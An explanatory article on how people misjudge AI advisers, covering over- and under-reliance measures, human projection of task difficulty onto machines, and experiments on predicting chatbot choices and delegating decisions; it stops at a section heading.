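# How people misjudge AI and robots: cognitive biases in shared decisions and the habit of measuring machines by human standards

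## What counts as misjudging a machine?

Many people now make decisions with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system or a robot. Usually the machine makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to act on it. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have found that people make systematic errors in these decisions. They follow machines that are wrong and overrule machines that are right, often because they misunderstand what the machine can do. Some of these errors also occur when the adviser is human. Others come from the habit of assuming that a machine's abilities follow the same pattern as a person's. People then expect a machine to do badly at tasks that people find hard, and to do well at one task because it did well at another.

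A radiologist reading a mammogram sees a faint shadow and judges it probably harmless. She then sees that a program has rated the same image as suspicious. To decide what to do, she has to judge how good the program is on images of this kind, whether it is right about this one, and how good she is herself. She can get one of these judgements wrong and the others right. She may know the program's accuracy to the percentage point and still not know whether it is wrong about this image. Or she may assess the program well but overrate her own skill.

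Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a program's ratings, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the wrong ratings cut the share of correct readings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. These drops show that the wrong ratings did harm, but whether the radiologists misjudged the program depends on what they had reason to expect of it.

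### When an error is a bias

*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling et al., 2021) describes cognitive biases as systematic and universal tendencies that distort how people process information and make the outcome inaccurate, suboptimal or wrong. "Systematic" means that the errors lean the same way over many cases and do not cancel out, so a single mistake is not enough to show bias. Researchers need a benchmark to tell which way the errors lean, and studies of human judgement about machines use several.

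The simplest benchmark is the truth about the case, such as whether a biopsy shows cancer. This benchmark is harsh, because someone who sensibly follows a program that is right 95 times in 100 is still judged wrong whenever the program errs. A second benchmark is the machine's actual accuracy, which can be compared with what a person expects of it. The most demanding benchmark is Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for how much new evidence should change a belief.

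Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 30 per cent before she sees the program's rating, and the program flags 80 per cent of cancers and 20 per cent of harmless shadows. Among 100 such patients, 30 have cancer, and the program flags 24 of them. It also flags 14 of the 70 who do not have cancer. Of the 38 flagged patients, 24 have cancer, so a flag should raise her estimate from 30 to about 63 per cent. She gives the flag too little weight if her estimate rises only to 40 per cent, and too much weight if it rises to 90.

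The sum holds only if the program's flag adds something to what she has already seen. If the flag is based on the same shadow she noticed, it partly repeats her own evidence and should move her less. Radiologists seem to overlook this overlap. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance.

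Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the error rates that a Bayesian calculation requires. A dashboard light that calls for engine service, for example, doesn't come with them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that in such cases there is no single Bayesian answer without assumptions about how the person views the source. They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave its verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. Those who were already nearly certain hardly changed their estimates when the verdict agreed with them, and changed them most when it contradicted them. The standard model, a variant of Bayes' rule with one fixed view of the source's reliability, predicts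 small changes near certainty and larger ones in the middle. About half of the participants had received the program's accuracy and error rates, and they showed the same pattern. People clearly depart from the standard model, but not every departure is necessarily a mistake, since a verdict that flatly contradicts someone may give them reason to reconsider how reliable their own judgment is.

How we interpret changes over time also depends on the choice of benchmark. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracks how often radiologists disagreed with a program that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, after their hospital system introduced it. Their diagnoses and the program's output converged, but the rate of agreement alone doesn't show why. It could be automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It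 could equally be sound learning, if the radiologists saw how the flagged patients fared and adjusted their expectations.

### Reliance and calibration

Reliance means acting on a machine's output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still take the advice as the best option available, or trust the adviser and turn down a particular tip. Over-reliance is following a machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers have not settled on a definition of appropriate reliance, but one common definition, given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

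Calibration is how closely someone's estimate of a machine's accuracy, or of their own, matches the actual accuracy. A radiologist who expects a program to be right nine times in ten, when it is right eight times in ten, is miscalibrated by ten percentage points. An accurate overall estimate would not, by itself, tell her which two images in ten to doubt.

To see whether people can tell, researchers commonly ask for an answer first, then show the machine's answer, then allow a revision. Schemmer and colleagues draw two ratios from such data:

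- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the machine right, the share in which the person switched to the machine's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the machine wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both leave out cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start, because then no one can tell which of them the final answer relied on.

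To see how the ratios work, suppose a person and a machine each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The person gets 70 right and the machine gets 80. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10. The person then sees the machine's answers and may revise their own.

| Who is right at first | Cases | After the person has seen the machine's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 right |
| Only the machine | 20 | 13 right (the person switches), 7 wrong (under-reliance) |
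| Only the person | 10 | 6 right (the person holds firm), 4 wrong (over-reliance) |
| Neither | 10 | 0 right |
| Total | 100 | 79 right |

RAIR is 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent, and RSR is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. With the machine's advice, the person gets 79 answers right. That is nine more than the person alone, one fewer than the machine alone, and 11 fewer than someone who always knew whom to believe. Someone who accepted every answer from the machine would score 100 per cent on RAIR and zero on RSR, and would get 80 right.

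By the definitions above, this example contains four cases of over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that about ten of them used an older way of counting, which ignores the person's first answer. That method also counts the ten questions that the person and the machine both got wrong, because the person ended up agreeing with a wrong machine, so the total is 14. About ten of the other studies used RAIR and RSR. Two studies that both report "over-reliance" may therefore have measured different things. The review also found that 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, many of them crowd workers on tasks outside their own expertise.

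Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a deeper objection to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. They argue that this definition confuses the ability to know how often the machine is right with the ability to choose well in the case at hand. They define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the machine, and they separate the loss caused by a poor level of reliance from the loss caused by following the machine in the wrong cases. In the example, the person sides with the machine in 17 of 30 disagreements and gets 79 answers right, against an ideal of 90. Someone who sided with it just as often, but in the best-chosen cases, would get 87 right. Three of the 11 lost answers therefore come from following the machine too rarely, and eight from following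 it in the wrong cases. Urging this person to rely on the machine more would do little good, because following it every time would gain only one answer.

The ideal of 90 is optimistic. Guo and colleagues instead set the ceiling at what a perfect Bayesian reasoner could achieve with the information on the screen. Some machine errors follow a pattern that a person can learn, but others are random. Schemmer and colleagues observe that if all the errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the person or the machine, whichever is better on average.

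The first experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why the two ratios should be read together. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program that was right on half of the reviews chosen for the test. In the group that received the advice without explanations, RSR was 72 per cent and RAIR 30 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. But a RAIR of 30 per cent means that participants also kept their own answer in 70 per cent of the cases where they were wrong and the advice was right. They kept their answers almost equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, which looks more like reluctance to change their answers than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

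Physicians did better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians made 736 decisions on dermatology questions, first alone and then with the answer and cited sources of a large language model (an AI system trained on text, the kind behind chatbots). Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They adopted 110 of the system's 171 corrections, a RAIR of 64.3 per cent, and kept 31 of the 48 right answers that it disputed, an RSR of 64.6 per cent. They followed right advice far more often than wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some degree. The same counts imply that the system alone was right in 87.5 per cent of the decisions, and that either the physician or the system was right in 94 per cent. The physicians' final accuracy was still about five points below the system's, much like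 that of the person in the invented example.

### Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism

It is hard to know when a machine is right, partly because people judge it by what they know best, which is other people. They do this in two ways that are easily confused. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as understanding or intention, to something that is not human, as when a user believes that a chatbot is sorry for its mistake. Anthropocentrism about competence is using human ability as the measure of what a machine can do, which doesn't require believing that the machine has an inner life. Someone may think a program only does arithmetic and still assume that if it can do a task people find hard, it can also do one they find easy, because people who can do the first can usually do the second.

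This assumption can lead people to overrate a machine. Leading AI systems have reached gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Any person who can solve those problems can count the chairs in a photograph, so a user may ask an AI system to count them and not check the answer. Yet the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) lists counting objects in an image among the tasks that general-purpose systems still struggled with.

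The same assumption leads a user to underrate the machine if they start with the photograph. An adult who cannot count chairs would be no good at mathematics, so a user who sees the program miscount may never show it the equation it could have solved.

Some authors use "anthropocentrism" more narrowly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses it to mean underrating a system, the opposite of anthropomorphism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs it with "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's term for dismissing a capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form. The broader sense is more useful for studying everyday decisions, because the same comparison with people can lead someone to overrate or underrate a machine. Both errors rest on the premise that human intelligence is the standard form of intelligence, which Korteling and colleagues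 reject.

### The biases and their effects

*Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a short review by de Brito Duarte and Campos, covers confirmation bias, automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring, among others. Two other errors, human projection and overgeneralisation, grow out of anthropocentrism, and a third concerns how people see themselves. The title of *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this third error an "illusion of human competence" that can hinder appropriate reliance on AI.

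| Bias | Judgement it distorts | What it does to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Human projection | How good the machine is | The person expects the machine to fail where people fail, and checks it in the wrong places. |
| Overgeneralisation | How good the machine is | One success or failure shifts the person's expectations about tasks on which it has little bearing. |
| Algorithm aversion | How good the machine is | The person prefers a human judgement to a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. |
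| Automation bias | Whether it is right this time | The machine's output takes the place of the person's own search for evidence. |
| Anchoring | Whether it is right this time | The final answer stays too close to whichever answer came first, the machine's or the person's own. |
| Confirmation bias | Whether it is right this time | The person accepts output that fits an existing view with little checking, and discounts output that does not. |
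| Misplaced confidence | How good one is oneself | The person keeps wrong answers out of overconfidence, or gives up right ones out of self-doubt. |

These names describe patterns of behaviour, and one decision can fit several of them. If the radiologist drops a correct reading because the program's rating contradicts it, she may have stopped looking once the rating appeared, which is automation bias. Or she may have looked again but stayed too close to the rating, which is anchoring. De Brito Duarte and Campos note that a recommendation shown from the outset can act as an anchor, while one that arrives after the person has formed an opinion may only reinforce it.

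## Do people expect machines to fail and choose as people do?

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old child. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. The psychologist Steven Pinker later wrote that the main lesson of AI research is that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are ...". He meant hard and easy for people, which is how most of us judge a task, including one we are about to give to a machine.

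Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Natural selection has refined seeing, grasping and walking over hundreds of millions of years, so we do them well without noticing how much work they take. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so we do it slowly and with effort, and a machine doesn't have to be very good at it to match us.

This explanation fits today's machines less well than those of Moravec's time. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, reproduce a ranking of AI capabilities that puts visual perception and face recognition, both very old skills, in the top tier with language. Planning and motor coordination are in the middle. The bottom tier, which AI research has rarely explored, includes empathy, self-reflection and cognitive flexibility. Mineault and colleagues argue that training data explain the unevenness. AI systems learn mostly from text,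 images and other records of human activity, so they do well at skills that are well recorded and skills that developers can easily test. They remain unreliable at skills that shape our behaviour but leave little record, which the paper calls "cognitive dark matter".

Metacognition, the ability to notice that one's own work is going wrong and change course, is one such skill. A finished report doesn't show the mistakes its writer caught along the way. To show what the absence of metacognition looks like, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) to build a web application for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models could not do this reliably from a single prompt. They produced hundreds of lines of valid code and a working board with draggable pieces, but the positions on the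 board were usually impossible. In one, it was White's turn and Black was already in check. The program had imported a chess library that could have tested whether the positions were legal.

The explanation is plausible, but it is easier to apply after a failure than before one. Much of the paper proposes ways to collect the missing data, such as tracking people's eye movements, having them think aloud, or recording their brain activity during complex tasks. To properly test the explanation, researchers could train models on such data and see whether they fail in less surprising ways. For someone deciding whether to use a machine, it hardly matters whether evolution or training data is the better explanation. In either case, how hard a task feels to us may be a poor guide to how hard it is for the machine.

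### Human projection

People still predict a machine's performance from features that predict human performance, such as how hard a task is for people. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. Their model starts with how we judge other people. It assumes that every agent, human or machine, has an ability the observer doesn't know, and that every task has a difficulty the observer does know. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Passing a hard task is better evidence of high ability than passing an easy one, and failing an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Testing agencies make much the same assumptions when they score school examinations.

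Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong agents pass 98 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones, while weak agents pass 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones. If the agent fails an easy task, the chance that it is strong drops from 50 per cent to 2 in 22, or 9 per cent, because 2 in 100 strong agents would fail the task, compared with 20 in 100 weak ones. Failing a hard task lowers the chance only to 33 per cent, because 40 in 100 strong agents would fail it, as would 80 in 100 weak ones.

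Suppose a machine's success doesn't depend on how hard a task is for people. A strong machine passes 80 per cent of tasks of every kind, and a weak one passes 50 per cent. After a failure, the chance that the machine is strong is 29 per cent, whether people find the task easy or hard.

| Tasks | Strong agents pass | Weak agents pass | Chance of "strong" after a failure | Chance of "strong" after a success |
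|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 80% | 9% | 55% |
| Hard | 60% | 20% | 33% | 75% |
| Any, if difficulty is irrelevant | 80% | 50% | 29% | 62% |

An observer who applies the human rule to this machine will judge it far too harshly after it fails an easy task (9 per cent, when the right answer is 29) and too favourably after it succeeds at a hard one (75 per cent, not 62).

Dreyfuss and Raux allow for people who only partly project human difficulty onto machines. In their model, a person's estimate of how hard a task is for a machine is a weighted average of the task's difficulty for people and its actual difficulty for the machine. The weight on human difficulty is λ, which runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). They derive this formula by assuming that people start from human difficulty and then correct it with whatever they know about the machine, so λ is closer to 1 when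 that knowledge is vaguer.

On this account, someone who knows nothing about a machine has good reason to project human difficulty onto it, and Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether doing so is a bias. A user could instead ignore human difficulty and learn from the machine's results task by task. This would avoid the distortion, but it might take much longer, and the user would miss out on a useful machine in the meantime. Projection is therefore a better shortcut the more closely the machine's failures follow human difficulty.

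### The test with school mathematics

To test whether people project human difficulty onto machines, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which a machine's failures do not follow human difficulty. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of wrong answers from adults recruited online. In August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82 per cent right, against 67 per cent for the adults, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including problems that almost every adult solved. Human difficulty explained 0.2 per cent of the variation in its results.

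The participants in the main experiment each tried to solve ten problems. For each problem, 222 of them estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had got it right, and 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had. Neither group heard about the other, the instructions never mentioned difficulty, and accurate estimates earned a small bonus.

When a problem was ten percentage points harder for people, participants' estimates fell by an average of 6.7 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate barely changed. Participants expected it to solve about 90 per cent of the easiest problems and 65 per cent of the hardest, but it solved roughly 80 per cent of both. Their average estimate of 80 per cent was almost exactly right, but they were wrong to expect ChatGPT to fail more often on the problems people find harder.

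The slope for ChatGPT was only half as steep as the slope for people, perhaps because participants projected only partly. But they may also have projected fully while believing that ChatGPT was better at mathematics, which would flatten the slope because difficulty matters less to an agent of high ability. To compare ChatGPT with people who were also thought to be able, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. These participants' estimates for a person had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. This suggests that much of the difference comes from a higher opinion of the machine, and that participants treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at mathematics.

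The experiment also tested what people learn from a single result. Participants estimated the chance that the agent had solved a very hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. As the model predicts, they raised their estimates more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. For ChatGPT, difficulty had a much weaker effect after failures than after successes. Based on the measured slopes, an easy failure lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a hard failure, while a hard success raised them by about 13 points more than an easy success. One possible reason is that people also generalise between similar tasks. A hard failure is weaker evidence of low ability than an easy one, but people may partly make up for this by treating it as a sign that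 the agent will fail other hard problems.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and Dreyfuss and Raux say they do not claim that its flat results apply to AI in general. Their evidence about people is less likely to become outdated, because participants made their first estimates before seeing ChatGPT's results on these problems. They expected it to fail where people fail, which might have been correct for a different model.

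### From expectations to choices

People who project should also divide work badly between people and machines. A firm might have two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard, and a machine that is better than people only at the hard kind. The firm tries the machine on the hard tasks and sees it do well. If the firm judges by a single scale of ability, it concludes that the machine is better than people at both kinds and gives it the easy tasks as well. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm that projects fully ends up using the machine for everything or for nothing, even when using it for only one kind of task would be best. Using it for nothing is always stable, because a firm that never tries the machine never sees evidence against its low opinion. In an extension of the model in which the technology improves over time, the firm adopts the machine too late and then uses it too widely.

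To test this, the researchers built two sets of problems from the same school tests. People solved 78 per cent of the "blue" problems and 23 per cent of the "green" ones, and the AI's success rate was 66 per cent on both, so the best plan was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. For each of 60 problems, 30 of each colour, participants chose whether a person or the AI should answer, and then saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided, for more money, who should answer ten more problems of each colour.

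Half of the participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half met it as a "black box", which the instructions described without referring to humans. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that the human-like presentation would increase projection. In the Morgan group, 34 per cent gave everything to the AI, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. The Morgan group also chose the best plan less often (55 per cent, compared with 73 per cent).

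These percentages come from 59 and 58 people, so they are not precise. An earlier round with 309 participants also found less over-adoption with the black box, but no rise in the share who chose the best plan. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which colour was harder for people, so for the second round the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The black-box presentation also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which by itself would make them hand over less, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants' beliefs at the end are further evidence of reduced projection. If they were still judging the AI by a single scale of ability, their expectations about its success on easy and hard problems would be correlated, but in the black-box group they no longer were.

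Over-adoption did little harm in this experiment. With the best plan, an average of 14.4 of the final 20 problems would be solved correctly, compared with 13.2 if every problem went to the AI and 10.1 if every problem went to people.

Dreyfuss and Raux then looked at how people react to strange mistakes outside mathematics, using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey searches a set of questions with approved answers for the one closest to the parent's question, and shows its answer. When it fails, it gives a sound answer to the wrong question. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

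The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of answers like these, which parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable as misunderstandings. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers from Dewey followed by two failures. One group saw the more reasonable failures and the other saw the less reasonable ones. Confidence in Dewey's accuracy fell by 80 per cent more after the less reasonable failures, and trust fell by 75 per cent more. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable failures, 49 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen the less reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the second (about six) used it. Because so few people used it,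 the choice of link is much firmer evidence than the later use.

The parents treated an odd misunderstanding as a sign of a poor adviser, as it would be in a person. It was a weaker sign in Dewey, because most of its answers were useful and it matches questions by a different measure of similarity than a reader would use. Odd mistakes are also arguably less worrying than ordinary ones. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food can see at once that the answer is wrong, but may not notice a plausible mistake.

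### An experiment in which easy errors mattered little

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern in people's willingness to use an AI tool, but mostly did not. They showed each of 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, which the researchers placed either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

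Participants then bid to use the tool themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each diagram, they stated the most they would pay to try, and the software drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid that price and went ahead. Under this rule, the best strategy for participants is to bid the amount they expect to earn on average from the attempt, so someone who sees a 50% chance of success should bid 25 cents.

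Seeing more errors lowered the bids, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Diagram type made little difference to the bids, which averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a gap Anthis and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. But scores on a questionnaire about how useful participants expect AI to be for them were worse after errors on simple diagrams. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors also bid less if the errors were on simple diagrams. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

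Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care about whether a tool's pattern of failure matches what they expected and how clearly they can see the pattern. Unlike a person, a calculator is superb at arithmetic and incapable of conversation, but we use it without hesitation because we know exactly what to expect. In the experiment, the attempts ran roughly from simplest to most complex or the reverse, so people could easily notice that the tool failed on the simple ones. A strange pattern may not put people off if they can learn it. The researchers propose testing this by making the pattern hard to spot, for instance by tying errors to unusual characters in the labels.

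The design of the diagram experiment offers another explanation. In the experiments with ChatGPT and school problems, participants saw a single result before revising their estimate. In the diagram experiment, anyone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on all the complex ones. With the invented numbers above, the chance that an agent is strong is 9 per cent after an easy failure alone and 33 per cent after a hard failure alone, a gap of 24 points. If the agent that failed the easy task also succeeds at a hard one, and the agent that failed the hard task also succeeds at an easy one, the chances become 23 and 38 per cent, a gap of 15 points. In the Rasch model, the simplest model that testing agencies use, the gap disappears because only the total number of right answers affects the estimate of ability. Someone who projected human difficulty perfectly onto the tool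 could therefore have made the same bids in both conditions.

The two results may also be closer in size than they look. Failing an easy task lowered ChatGPT's expected chance of success by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. With a prize of 50 cents, that difference is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and their estimate has a margin of error of roughly 2 cents either way. Their experiment gives good reason to doubt a large effect on use, but it cannot exclude an effect as small as the one Dreyfuss and Raux measured.

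Other differences could matter as well. Participants in the diagram experiment had to write the tool's instructions, so their bids also depended on confidence in their own prompts. Some may have learned the pattern and bid less for simple diagrams but more for complex ones, which an average over both would hide. Users may also have got used to AI that fails at easy things, which would fit the stronger reaction among people who pay little attention to AI. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that people can think worse of a tool after an easy mistake without using it much less. Anthis and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022), in which people judged a model less accurate when it made its errors on items described as easy, so the evidence on beliefs is mostly consistent.

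### Expecting a machine to choose as people do

Many decisions that people now hand to AI systems have no single right answer, such as how much risk to take with savings or how much to give to charity, because the best choice depends on what the user wants. For these decisions, the user has to predict what the system will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) found that people expect an AI to choose much as people in general do, and much as they would themselves.

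In January 2025, 300 US adults made nine decisions with real money at stake. They decided how much of a sum to gamble, how much extra they would need in return for waiting another month for a payment, how much to share with a stranger, and how to play two strategic games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen on average when deciding for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10 per cent. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants did not know this.

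Two numbers describe people's predictions of the AI's choice. The first, r, is the share of the gap between the average person's choice and the AI's choice that people anticipate. If r is 1, people on average predict the AI correctly, and if r is 0, they on average expect it to choose like the average person. The second, ρ (rho), is the share of a person's own departure from the average that carries over into their prediction. If ρ is 0, generous and selfish people make the same prediction, and if ρ is 1, their predictions differ as much as their own choices.

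Take the decision about how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. People gave 27.3 on average and GPT-4o gave 48.9, a gap of about 21.7. The average prediction was 31.7, only 4.4 above the human average, so r is 4.4 divided by 21.7, or 0.20. For this decision ρ was 0.35. Consider a participant who gives away 50 tokens, which is 22.7 more than average. Her expected prediction has three parts:

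- the human average, 27.3
- the part of the AI's difference that people anticipate, 4.4
- the part of her own difference that she projects, 0.35 × 22.7, or 7.9

Together they come to about 40. For someone who gives nothing, the last part is negative, so the prediction is about 22. Both people are predicting the same chatbot, which gave 48.9 no matter who asked.

Across the nine decisions, r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so people anticipated at most a fifth of the difference between the AI and the average person. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, people cooperated 57 per cent of the time and expected the AI to cooperate 51 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o did so only about 10 per cent of the time. In one gamble, people wagered 32 of 100 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would wager more, at 36, but GPT-4o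 wagered 12. He and colleagues calculate r from distances, ignoring direction, so this decision still gets a value of 0.15, although people anticipated none of the difference.

The values of ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. To check whether participants were just remembering their own choices and repeating them as predictions, He and colleagues included a prediction about sharing 200 tokens, a decision participants had not made themselves. People who had been generous in the other sharing decisions predicted a more generous AI here too, while their choices in the gambles explained little of this prediction. Participants seem to have attributed their own generosity to the chatbot.

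People also project their own choices onto each other. In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other participants' choices. They projected about as strongly as the first group had onto the AI, but their average predictions were considerably more accurate. If you don't know what others would do, your own choice is a reasonable clue to what a typical person would do, so a positive ρ isn't proof of irrationality. Projection leads to errors when the thing you are predicting is not a typical person.

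No measure of experience with AI was associated with more accurate predictions about GPT-4o. People who used AI tools at least two days a week projected about as much as people who used them less, and paying subscribers projected about as much as non-subscribers. People who had used a text-based chatbot before projected slightly more than those who had not. These comparisons are between people who chose to use AI and people who did not, so they don't show what practice with feedback would do. Ordinary use may teach people little because they can ask a chatbot for recipes every day without seeing how it would divide money with a stranger.

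It is uncertain how far r applies beyond GPT-4o. He and colleagues had the model answer immediately, without written reasoning, and when they compared the predictions with the choices of three other models, a few were closer to the AI's choices than to people's. They expect that future models may choose more as people imagine, which would make this part of the misperception less harmful. Their finding about ρ should last longer, because people with different preferences who project them onto the same AI cannot all predict its answer correctly.

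### How better alignment can harm users

He and colleagues define an AI's alignment as how closely its choices match what users want. They show that closer alignment can make users worse off if they already overestimate how aligned the AI is.

Suppose a user has to choose a number, and her loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the best one. She can make her usual choice, which is off by 10 on average, for a loss of 100. She can take the time to find the best number, but she is busy, and the effort would be worse for her than a loss of 100. Or she can let an AI choose. She sees only half of the AI's error, so her r is 0.5.

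The first AI is always off by 22, so delegating to it would mean a loss of 22 squared, or 484. She believes the error is 11 and the loss would be 121. That is still more than the 100 she loses by doing her usual thing, so she doesn't delegate. An improved AI is off by 18. She believes its error is 9 and the loss would be 81, so she delegates and loses 18 squared, or 324. Her loss more than triples because the improvement persuades her to delegate while the AI is still too inaccurate to justify it. A user who saw the errors correctly would have refused both AIs.

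With these numbers, the trap lies between errors of 10 and 20. Above 20, even a user who sees only half the error does not delegate. Below 10, delegating really is better than her usual choice. The trap would be much wider with an r as low as the values in the experiment. If r were 0.2, it would run from 10 to 50. The improvement hurts her only because it changes her behaviour, and it could not have hurt her if she had delegated to both AIs or to neither.

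Projecting their own preferences onto an AI also leads people to delegate too much, because it makes the AI seem better suited to them than it is. Oddly, people with unusual tastes may do better than people whose tastes are slightly less unusual, because even with some projection they can tell that the AI would not choose as they would, so they keep the decision. These results come from a simple model in which people can't correct their beliefs. Users who saw the consequences of delegating might learn to stop, though the consequences of many of these decisions, such as investments, take years to appear.

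### Human difficulty and the models of 2026

Whether projection still misleads people about the success of AI depends on how closely current models' failures follow what people find difficult. One relevant measure for software work is a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mineault and colleagues report that it grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026 model. METR, which makes these measurements, cautions that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours.

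Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. From GPT-4 to Mythos, the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time have been about a fifth as long as the tasks it completes half the time. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would therefore complete tasks of about three hours 80 per cent of the time. One reason is that longer tasks have more steps at which a model can go wrong. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it has about an even chance of finishing 69 steps. Models since GPT-4 do somewhat better on long tasks than this calculation implies, which Mineault and colleagues attribute to the extra training that developers give a model after it has learned from text. People's success falls even more slowly as tasks get longer, probably because they notice and repair mistakes.

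In software, expecting AI to struggle where people do gives a useful forecast, because the AI does fail more often on jobs that take people longer. GPT-3.5's results on school mathematics were very different, staying flat as problems got harder for people. Duration isn't quite the same as difficulty, though, since a task can be long and dull without being hard.

Human difficulty can also mislead people about a model that solves nearly every problem in a set, because its results are again flat across difficulty levels, but near 100 per cent. If people still gave such a model a 65 per cent chance on the hardest school problems, as they did with ChatGPT, they would underrate it there by about 35 points, compared with about 15 for GPT-3.5. The time-horizon data cannot show whether people's expectations have risen along with the models. Testing that directly would require repeating the school-mathematics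 experiment with a current model and current users.

The chess application shows how the difficulty of a task for people may mislead a reviewer, even when it predicts a model's overall success quite well. A reviewer would naturally test the draggable pieces, because they were the hard part to write, and might not check whether the positions were legal. But the models of late 2025 usually went wrong on the positions. Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to fix this fault, and scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve, rose steeply during 2026. More broadly, they claim that it remains hard to predict what a model will fail at. If they are right, a reviewer should also check the parts that a person would have found too easy to get wrong.

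## What do people conclude from one success or one failure?

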